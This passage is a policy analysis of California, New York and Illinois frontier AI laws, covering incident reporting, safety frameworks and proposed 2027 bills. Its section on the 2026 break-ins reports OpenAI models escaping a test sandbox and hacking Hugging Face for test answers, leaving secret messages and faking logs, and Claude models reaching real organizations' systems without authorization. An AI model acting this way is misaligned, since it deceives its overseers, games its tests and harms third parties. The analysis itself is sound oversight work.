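Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline for New York, with a duty to report only once an incident had definitely taken place, but she made a late concession to legislative leaders, who won a 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" test, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The test can matter more than the number of days. Suppose a developer's staff have good evidence on 1 March that an out-of-control frontier model has injured someone, and they confirm it on 20 March. In New York and Illinois, the report is due on 4 March. In California, if "discovering" an incident means confirming it, the report is due on 4 April.

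The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. A loss of control that is about to kill someone but has not yet injured anyone does not meet that definition unless the model has also deceived its developer in the required way. For most emergencies, the duty to warn within 24 hours therefore begins only after the first injury, though other laws may require a company to call the police sooner.

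A report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description. All three states also provide for stating whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to. Members of the public can also file reports, so a company attacked by an AI system could presumably file one, although the agencies need not review public reports.

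The public will learn little from incident reports because all three states exempt them from their public records laws. California and Illinois allow officials to share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but officials must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives the new office more freedom to share incident reports and also lets it share companies' periodic summaries of risk from internal use. The sharing provisions in California and Illinois do not mention those summaries, and officials there must restrict them to people with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena criticize such restrictions because unreleased models are a likely source of information that matters for national security.

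The governor and the legislature receive yearly summaries of the incidents, anonymized and aggregated. Because there are so few frontier developers, an agency may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep a company anonymous.

Developers may eventually be able to report under a federal rule instead, if the state agency designates one that is at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require developers to send copies to its office, so the office would not depend on federal officials to forward them.

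### The break-ins of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 tested California's definition, the only one then in force. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August, says the intrusion went on for several days before Hugging Face detected it.

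Anthropic then reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests and disclosed on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. By September it had disclosed a fourth case. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet, so it had not broken out of a closed environment as OpenAI's models had.

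Nobody has reported a death or injury from these events, and the losses were far below $1 billion. That rules out three of the four categories, leaving only deception. Loss of control is among those ruled out, even though the OpenAI case looks like loss of control in the ordinary sense.

Arnold and Llerena applied that category to the OpenAI case in July and found each part uncertain. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but public reporting at the time did not show whether the models had tried to hide their actions. The exception for tests probably did not apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability on a set task, not to cause an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest part to show, because an intrusion with no injuries and limited financial harm falls far short of mass casualties.

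Later evidence strengthened the case that this was deception. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the research group METR found that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log that the developer relies on for monitoring is close to a textbook example of the category. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traced the behaviour back to May and called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

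The argument about catastrophic risk is also less settled than Arnold and Llerena suggest. The deception category requires increased risk, not harm, and an unsupervised cyberattack by a model that has escaped its developer's control combines two of the three listed routes to catastrophe. But OpenAI could say that it was already testing the models' hacking ability, so the break-in revealed a risk without increasing it. The acts do not specify what the increase should be measured against, so a developer could have defended either reporting the incident or not reporting it.

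Cal OES thought no report was required. Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The hearing's background paper summarizes SB 53 as requiring reports of death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but omits deception. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thought Newsom should have signed his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047.

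The deception category does not fit the Claude cases, because Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found recklessness but no attempt at concealment. In addition, the duty to report covers only frontier models. If a model involved was one of the Claude models that Kaplan described as below the computing threshold, Anthropic would not have had to report even a fatal incident.

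Both companies therefore publicly disclosed events that, in the state's view, they had no duty to report. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), Meta disclosed a similar break-in within days, and none of these cases triggered the California law. If any of the companies also sent Cal OES a report, it would stay confidential because such reports are exempt from public records law. From January, the same events would be no more reportable in New York or Illinois, because those states use the same definitions as California.

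Wherever the reporting threshold is set, a company that monitors its tests badly will discover fewer incidents and so report fewer. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, and the reporting section does not require a developer to search its records. Anthropic found the incidents in its review because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

### Narrow and broad definitions

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. As Constantin describes the proposal, developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. Such a rule would cover the Hugging Face break-in without requiring proof of deception or injury, but it would not cover a model that escaped and attacked nobody, or one that deceived only its developer.

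The proposal would add the most coverage during training. SB 53 already covers incidents with unreleased models, but a model partway through a planned run of 2 × 10^26 operations may not yet have used enough computing to count as a frontier model. In the Hugging Face case, the main obstacle to mandatory reporting was the lack of serious harm, not that one of the models was unreleased.

Congress may go further with the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that would define a reportable incident without requiring actual harm. Nobody has formally introduced the draft yet, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. Under such a definition, the Hugging Face incident could have been reportable even though it caused no casualties.

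Arnold and Llerena argue for a broad definition mainly because a government would learn of a disaster with 50 casualties without a special report. They see the purpose of reporting as passing on what companies know and the public does not. They would include model theft and loss of control even when no harm results, and add unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. They also point out that the present deception test is circular in practice, because officials often need the details of an incident to judge whether it shows increased risk, but receive them only if the developer has already decided that it does.

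In its findings, California's legislature said it wanted timely reports so that the state could respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, which generally happens before anyone dies from them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) also treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and argues that California must make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

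The main arguments for a narrow definition are that it produces fewer reports and makes it clearer when one is due. Death and injury are easier to establish than deception, so a company can tell within hours whether it has to report. A broad rule could also send a small state office more reports than it can handle. Arnold and Llerena note that METR found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and a duty to report every attempt would produce many reports about trivial events. A broad rule would also have to make clear that the Hugging Face attack counts as one incident and not hundreds. About 700 agents joined that attack, according to Mission Local, and Hugging Face recorded some 17,600 hacking actions in four days.

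A company may also search less carefully if everything it finds creates legal work, and detailed reports about security weaknesses are themselves worth stealing. These problems are real, but most are reasons to make reports simple and secure rather than to wait for an injury before requiring them. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, a brief initial notice while a company is still containing an incident, and minimum standards for risk assessment so that a company cannot avoid reporting by not looking for risks. The states could keep their 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines for actual harm and imminent danger, and collect other reports every three months, when large developers already must submit summaries of risk from internal use.

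## Safety frameworks and transparency reports

The three frontier statutes require a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document containing its own safety rules. The statutes don't specify how safe a model has to be. A developer that breaks a promise in its framework violates state law, even if no other law would have required it to make that promise.

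Companies had already been writing such documents voluntarily. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the first appeared in September 2023, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the practice was common, but found that not every developer reported enough. The act made the companies' promises enforceable but left the companies to write them. New York and Illinois copied most of the scheme.

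### What a framework must cover

SB 53 lists ten topics. On each, it leaves the main decision to the developer:

| Topic | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| National and international standards and industry best practice | Which ones to adopt |
| Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Where to set them and how to test for them |
| Mitigations | Which safeguards to use and how strong to make them |
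| Review before release or extensive internal use | Who reviews the evidence, and what result would stop a release |
| Outside assessors | When to use them and how much to show them |
| Updates to the framework | What triggers an update, and when a changed model needs a new transparency report |
| Security of unreleased model weights | What kind of thief to defend against |
| Critical safety incidents | How to look for them and respond |
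| Internal governance | Who makes sure that staff follow the framework |
| Risk from internal use | How to supervise a model that might get round the company's oversight |

The framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, which is a weak requirement. A company could arguably meet it for outside assessors by writing that it hires them whenever it thinks they would be useful. If a company wrote only that it was willing to accept every risk, its framework would probably fail, because the act defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. A framework that falls between these two examples is hard to challenge.

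The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review doesn't have to result in changes.

### One model, from first use to release

Suppose a large frontier developer starts training a model in January and plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations. Its framework has a threshold for biological weapons. If a model can substantially help people without laboratory training make a dangerous pathogen, the developer will not release it until safeguards block at least 99% of testers' attempts to get that help.

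In March, employees begin using an early version of the model to write code and run experiments. The company doesn't have to disclose this publicly, because a transparency report is due only when the model is released. But it must send Cal OES, the state's emergency office, a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the company informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

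SB 53 does not specify what the summary must contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose questions for such reports, including how long a developer's models work without human direction, what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and whether the developer has tried to make a model fool its monitors. Officials would learn far more from the answers than from a statement that the company considers the risk low, which the act might allow.

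Developers have reasons to keep such details private. Competitors could learn of a new project from a sudden shift of computing power to internal work, or speed up their own projects in response. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing only outlines and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Since California already keeps the summaries confidential, fear of competitors is a weak reason for sending the state a vague summary.

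In April, the company's tests show that the model has crossed the biological threshold. The company adds filters and lets an outside laboratory try to bypass them. Sharing a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so this test does not require a transparency report either. The filters stop 99.4% of attempts, and the company's framework now permits release.

The company releases the model in June and must publish its transparency report by the release date. Any frontier developer's report must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and the general restrictions on its use, none of which concerns catastrophic risk. Because this developer is large, it must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it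 took under its framework. It can put everything in a system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with a new model. A summary might include the 99.4% figure or only state that the safeguards passed, since the act does not clearly require the figure.

The company may also redact what it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In this case, it removes the testers' most successful methods for getting past the filters. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The act has no procedure for checking whether a redaction was necessary.

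A week after the release, the chief executive tells an interviewer that the model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to interviews as well as to required documents. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who knew that 0.6% of attempts had succeeded would have trouble meeting those conditions. If the executive had instead quoted the test result accurately, the statement would still have been reasonable when made, even if someone found a new way past the filters in August.

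Large developers also may not make false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A developer whose framework requires an outside test would violate both the framework and this ban if it skipped the test and reported that it took place.

### When a model fails the company's own test

Suppose the filters had stopped only 95% of attempts. Releasing the model would break the framework and therefore the law. The company could improve the filters or keep the model in-house. It could also lower the requirement in its framework from 99% to 90%, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and release the model.

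SB 53 does not require a company's justification for changing its safety framework to be persuasive, and no state official has to approve the new version. The company may not lie about its reasons, because the law bans false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But it could truthfully write that "our competitors have released similar models with weaker filters," and that would count as a justification.

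The 30 days also allow a gap between a change and its publication. If the company adopts the lower figure on 1 May and releases the model on 10 May, it may not have to publish the change until 31 May. For the three weeks after the release, the published version would still contain a promise that the company had dropped. The act requires the company to publish and comply with the same document, so arguably it must comply with the published version until it replaces it, but the text is unclear on this.

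A developer must explain in its framework how it updates the document, so it could make its promises harder to change by committing to a month's public notice, or a board vote, before lowering any threshold. Skipping that step would then also be a violation, but nothing requires a developer to make such a commitment.

Companies have loosened important commitments since SB 53 took effect. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of the published frameworks. Until April 2026, Meta committed not to release any model it rated as high-risk. Its new framework allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level, and Meta openly described the switch in its list of changes. In February, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training whenever its security fell short of what a model's capabilities required. The new policy provides for delay in narrower circumstances,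 such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic said the new commitments were more realistic for a company acting alone.

Neither change is obviously reckless. Under its new rule, Meta takes account of whether safeguards work, which is sensible if its tests are good. In such cases, the law adds a requirement to explain the change publicly, which both companies might well have done anyway.

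### Why California let companies write the rules

After vetoing the stricter SB 1047, Governor Newsom turned to a working group of AI experts. Its study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), bases its principles on "trust but verify". According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, the measures the study discussed include having developers disclose evidence of misuse and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. They also include a public state register of AI incidents, like those for aviation and medicines. In July 2025, the month after the study came out, Senator Scott Wiener expanded his bill, SB 53, to build on this approach, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

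Ziosi and co-authors, in the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing the law, explain it as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. Because companies have most of the technical knowledge, the law lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose evidence that government can check and legislators can use later.

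A set of published frameworks can be useful even if each is imperfect. If four companies test for help with biological weapons and a fifth does not, officials can ask the fifth why. If all five use the same test and it fails to predict a real incident, legislators learn not to put that test into law.

So far California relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. It receives summaries instead of the underlying test results, and it has no equivalent of Illinois's yearly outside audit. Ziosi and co-authors regard SB 53 as a first step and write that the state still needs to get better at evaluating models and must decide how detailed frameworks should be. Two of them have since moved, one to Anthropic, which the law regulates, and the other to Cal OES, which helps administer it.

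### How good the frameworks are

The most detailed scores come from just before the law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, measure and reduce risks, and how they organize responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

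Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition. Most wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". This wording matters more now that a framework is legally binding, because a company that promised only to consider a pause would be unlikely to break that promise by continuing development. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

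The median score of 18% is less bad than it sounds, because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice and the study mainly measured whether a document contained a commitment, not how well the company carried it out. A more informative figure is 54%, the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve companies on each criterion. That is triple the median and would require no new safety practices.

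Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reached a similar ranking using broader letter grades. In December 2025, they gave the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, those of xAI and Meta a D+, and DeepSeek and Alibaba an F. By the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI's overall grade had fallen from a D to a fail, although that grade covers much more than its framework.

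Several companies prepared documents specifically for the new legal duties. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy. xAI issued a renamed framework on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

Having two documents makes it harder to tell which promises the state can enforce. The Responsible Scaling Policy also appears to meet the act's definition of a framework, but the compliance framework is more clearly enforceable because Anthropic could argue that it is the only one the law requires. The two documents can differ substantially. The older policy had planned for periodic, broad security tests by well-known expert attackers. According to Zhu, Anthropic removed this passage in February, leaving a more general statement in the compliance framework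 that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed.

### What changed after January 2026

Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, the strength of a promise or the consequence of a test result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of each change and its direction.

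These are the revisions by five major developers since SB 53 took effect, leaving out four smaller updates to Anthropic's policy:

| Framework | Date | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | New commitments | Changes clear from the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 3 of 21 |
| Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy) | 24 February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 28 of 86 |
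| Meta | 7 April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 27 of 81 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 14 of 27 |
| xAI | 30 June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account found |

Over the whole period from 2023, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That share falls to 48% of all material changes if the 173 new commitments are included. However, adding a commitment to publish a report may not make up for losing one to stop.

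Companies' accounts omitted or only partly described 64% of the material changes, including 70% of those that weakened a framework and 52% of those that strengthened one. The accounts did not mention 30% of the material changes even in general terms. Longer accounts were not much more complete. Anthropic's explanation of its February revision ran to more than 14,000 words but made clear only a third of the changes. Anthropic disclosed its smaller updates more fully because it published marked-up copies that showed every edit.

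SB 53 requires a justification but not a list of changes, so most of these accounts could satisfy it. There is no sign that the duty made revisions easier to follow. Companies failed to fully describe 60% of the changes in the three explained revisions before 2026 and 67% in the five after, but that is too few revisions to attribute the rise to the law. Anthropic has also removed the first three versions of its compliance framework from the website that hosts it. Readers can see its list of changes but can't check it against the old texts, which the act does not require companies to keep public.

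xAI is a different case. Its June revision replaced a numerical limit, a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK, with a general statement about acceptable risk. Zhu found no published explanation for this or any of xAI's earlier revisions. If the search missed nothing and the June changes were material under the act, that is hard to reconcile with the 30-day rule.

Microsoft's revision suggests that a legal minimum can replace a company's own stricter commitment. Microsoft used to promise to discuss possible improvements every six months. It now promises to do so every twelve months, and it attributed the change to "regulatory obligations". California's act and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers both require a yearly review.

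The exact percentages are uncertain. A Claude model first classified the changes, other runs and models checked the results, and no human besides Zhu classified the changes independently. The coders often disagreed on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. Counting by document section instead of by commitment lowers the 64% to 49%. Companies described their improvements more fully than their retreats in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, which makes this finding more dependable than any single figure. The people who write these accounts may care most about what they have added, so the finding doesn't prove concealment.

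### Self-written rules or fixed ones

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes a warning from the California study behind SB 53 that "Transparency alone is insufficient". The study gives the example of tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence.

Once the state can enforce a framework, companies also have an incentive to make it vague. A company that promises to block 99% of attacks takes on a legal risk that a competitor avoids by promising "appropriate" safeguards, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording. Zhu's data do not show that this has happened on a large scale. Of the changes to existing commitments, 78% weakened them before 2026 and 72% did so afterwards. But the law gives companies little reason to be precise, and some frameworks were already vague.

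The main reply is that a legislature would write worse rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three statutes by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. For example, Charnock and colleagues recommend two benchmarks for tracking how well internal models can automate AI research, but add that the most capable models may already be close to the maximum score. A statute that named those benchmarks could be out of date before it took effect. Politics also limits what legislatures enact. The state bills that passed were modest ones that resembled existing industry practice, as CSIS found, while the most demanding failed.

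This is a strong argument against writing a particular test or score into law, but a much weaker one against setting minimum standards for the frameworks themselves. A state could require every threshold to include a measurable condition and let the developer choose it. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction, which a marked-up copy would largely do. Neither rule depends on how models work, so new models would not make them out of date. The rules would not guarantee safety, but they would make it much easier to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

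In November 2026, Newsom proposed going further, with baseline safety standards and mandatory third-party oversight, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

### What New York adds

New York's RAISE Act gives a state office more power over the framework and reporting duties. Like the Illinois act, it makes large frontier developers file a disclosure statement. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement and has paid its share of the required charge. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes materially out of date. This resembles a licence, but the developer only has to file the statement and pay the charge, and does not have to provide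 evidence that the model is safe.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the payments fund the new office in the Department of Financial Services, an office that neither California's law nor earlier versions of New York's bill provided for. Steady funding could matter as much as legal powers, because an office needs technically skilled staff to notice when a long, polished framework contains few commitments.

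The office can also make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState quotes the act as allowing the department to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that help safety and transparency. That wording seems broad enough for a rule requiring developers to publish a marked-up copy of every revised framework or answer set questions about internal use. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power, so California would probably need a new act to require either.

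A New York rule that set a minimum level of safety would be harder to defend in court. The power MultiState quotes covers reporting and publication. In the New York State Senate's text, the legislature's stated aim is to create "more transparency", with safety depending partly on developers taking due care.

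## Binding limits on developing and releasing models

None of the three frontier statutes prohibits a developer from releasing a dangerous model if the developer's own framework allows it. A stricter law would set the limit itself, so a company could not remove it by revising its framework. California's legislature passed a bill of this kind in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed one in 2025, which Governor Hochul signed only after legislators agreed to an amendment that removed the limit. In December 2026, California legislators introduced two more, which would give a state agency powers that the earlier bills left to the courts.

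### SB 1047: reasonable care and a ban on release

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. A company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new covered model.

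The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from serious crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight, and other harms of comparable severity. The bill did not define "mass casualties", but it was clearer than SB 53 that a series of cyberattacks counted together and that a model was covered if it gave a human attacker precise instructions.

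Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release or use if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.

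A developer can meet a standard of reasonable care, which concerns what it did, and still fail a test of unreasonable risk, which concerns the danger that remains. For example, it could take every sensible precaution, find that its filters still failed too often, and have to keep the model off the market.

The developer would have made this judgement first, and no official would have had to approve a release. An earlier draft would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' yearly certifications, according to the legislative database LegiPlex. The final bill would have required a senior officer of the company to send the attorney general a signed assessment within 30 days of a model's first release or use. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, an idea that Illinois later took up. If the attorney general thought the risk unreasonable, he or she could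 then have sued.

The court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how it compared with those of similar developers, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. The comparison with other developers would have let the standard rise with industry practice. Once one developer could block 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, a competitor that blocked 70% would have had more trouble defending itself. But if every developer blocked 70%, each could have cited the others' similar results in its defense.

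Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing cost $200 million, the developer could have been fined up to $20 million, then $60 million. The fines would have applied only if the violation harmed people or property, involved theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer would not have been fined just for never writing a protocol. The attorney general could also have sought damages and a court order. The order was probably the stronger tool, because it could have stopped a release before anyone was hurt.

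One of Governor Newsom's objections to SB 1047 was that it selected models by size and cost and ignored where people used them. Its successor, SB 53, omits SB 1047's ban and duty of care.

### The RAISE Act before the governor's amendments

New York's legislature passed a similar ban nine months after that veto. The June 2025 version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime a model committed with no meaningful human intervention.

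The ban covered a developer's own use of its model as well as public release, because "deploy" included both. Training, developing or evaluating the model did not count as deployment. The exemption for evaluation mentioned "other frontier models", but the exemption for development did not. Using one model to help design the next was therefore arguably deployment, and the ban would have applied if that use was too risky. Courts will not resolve this question, because the act now in the code has no such ban.

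Gluck classed the prohibition as strict liability, meaning that a developer could be liable without having been careless. That is partly right, since the text did not let developers defend themselves by showing they had been careful, but a court would still have had to find the risk unreasonable. Unlike SB 1047, the act listed no factors for the court to consider. The developer first decided for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could obtain its safety protocol, with only the redactions that federal law required, and sue.

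Fines under New York's act could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California's SB 1047 would have capped them at 10% and 30% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. The two states' maximum fines were therefore equal for a model that cost $100 million to train, the minimum for an ordinary frontier model under New York's act. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed fines ten times as large as New York's. However, New York could have imposed its fines before any harm occurred.

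Legislators removed several provisions before the bill reached Hochul. The New York State Senate's first print, from March 2025, required audits, protected whistleblowers and set fines at 5% of what a developer had spent on computing to train all its frontier models, rising to 15% for repeat violations.

| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
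| Ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duty to have safeguards that prevent unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test records that would let outsiders repeat the tests | Yes | Yes | No; published summaries instead |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Main financial test for a large developer | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Same | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |

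The amendments also narrowed incident reporting. Under the June text, a developer had to report stolen model weights, or a model that acted on its own without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would have had a fair chance of meeting that test.

### AB 1: evaluators inside the company

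The two main California bills of December 2026 are only proposals. The legislature begins work in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, and Newsom's successor as governor, Xavier Becerra, would sign or veto the bills. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, is sponsoring both.

AB 1 would revise SB 53. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before releasing them. They would have to report critical safety incidents, which would include break-ins like those of the summer, within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger. The strictest duties would apply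 to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, including well-funded laboratories with no sales, which SB 53's revenue test leaves out.

Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *RTFB*, a commentary that endorses both bills, that AB 1 would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which are then even better at building AI systems.

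The state would assign evaluators to work inside each large developer. SB 1047's auditors would have reported once a year, whereas these evaluators could presumably see test results while the company was still discussing a release. Cal OES, the state's emergency office, could issue emergency orders suspending a model's training, use or release, Newsweek reported.

Under AB 1, the developer would still judge the risk first, but an official could overrule it without winning a lawsuit beforehand. That is a large change for fast-moving incidents, since a court case can take months. The emergency agency would also bear a heavy burden, because it would have to understand the evaluators' findings well enough to act on them and defend the order afterwards.

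### SB 27: limits on the pace of development

Senator Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit AI research itself. Its two main limits would apply to very large developers, which spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research, even if nobody had found a particular model to be dangerous.

From 1 April 2027, such a company could use no more than a fixed percentage of its computing for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now. If it were 40%, a company that uses 60 of its 100 units of computing for research would have to move 20 of them to serving customers or to safety work. Alternatively, it could keep all 60 and add 50 units for customers, since 60 is 40% of 150. The limit would be hardest on a laboratory with few customers. If it used 95 of its 100 units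 for research, it would have to move 55.

The other limit is a waiting period before a company can use a new model to speed up its own AI research. The period starts when the company last changes the model's weights, and its length is also left blank. If it were three months, a company that finished a model on 1 June could sell access to it immediately but could not let it write code for its successor until 1 September. Until then, the company could use the model only for customers, evaluation, further training, and safety or security work. Lifland and colleagues expect the cap on computing to slow development immediately and the waiting period to matter more once AI does most AI research.

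From July 2027, Cal OES could add limits or require developers to use a minimum share of their computing for safety. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the agency would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. Its main evidence would be developers' monthly reports on their models' capabilities, their use of computing, and how much their staff think AI speeds up the work.

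For the first 18 months, until 1 October 2028, no independent party would have to verify those reports, and Cal OES would have no power to audit the companies. Lifland and colleagues point out that each developer could also count its operations using whichever method made its research share look smallest. The attorney general could seek a court order and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of global revenue, whichever was higher. That percentage is also blank. At $1 million a day, a violation lasting a full year would cost at most $365 million, which the largest companies might consider worth paying.

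Both limits exempt models trained with 10^25 operations or less. Lifland and colleagues fear that companies would do their research with exempt models, because a new small model might outperform the older, larger models that the waiting period allows. Whether it would depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, it would take about 15 months before a new model trained with 10^25 operations could match an older one trained with 10^26, much longer than a waiting period of a few months. The exemption becomes a serious loophole only if efficiency is now improving considerably faster. Kaplan's disclosure that some frontier Claude models used less than 10^26 operations makes faster improvement plausible, but it does not show how far below 10^26 those models were.

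Another gap is that start-ups could use a large developer's newest model for AI research from the day of its release, while the developer would have to wait. The developer could perhaps buy the start-ups' results.

The April date is ambitious because an ordinary California statute passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, and an earlier start requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. Mowshowitz also mentions SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium. SB 11 is probably the "temporary moratorium on self-improving artificial intelligence" in KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

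### What the developers propose

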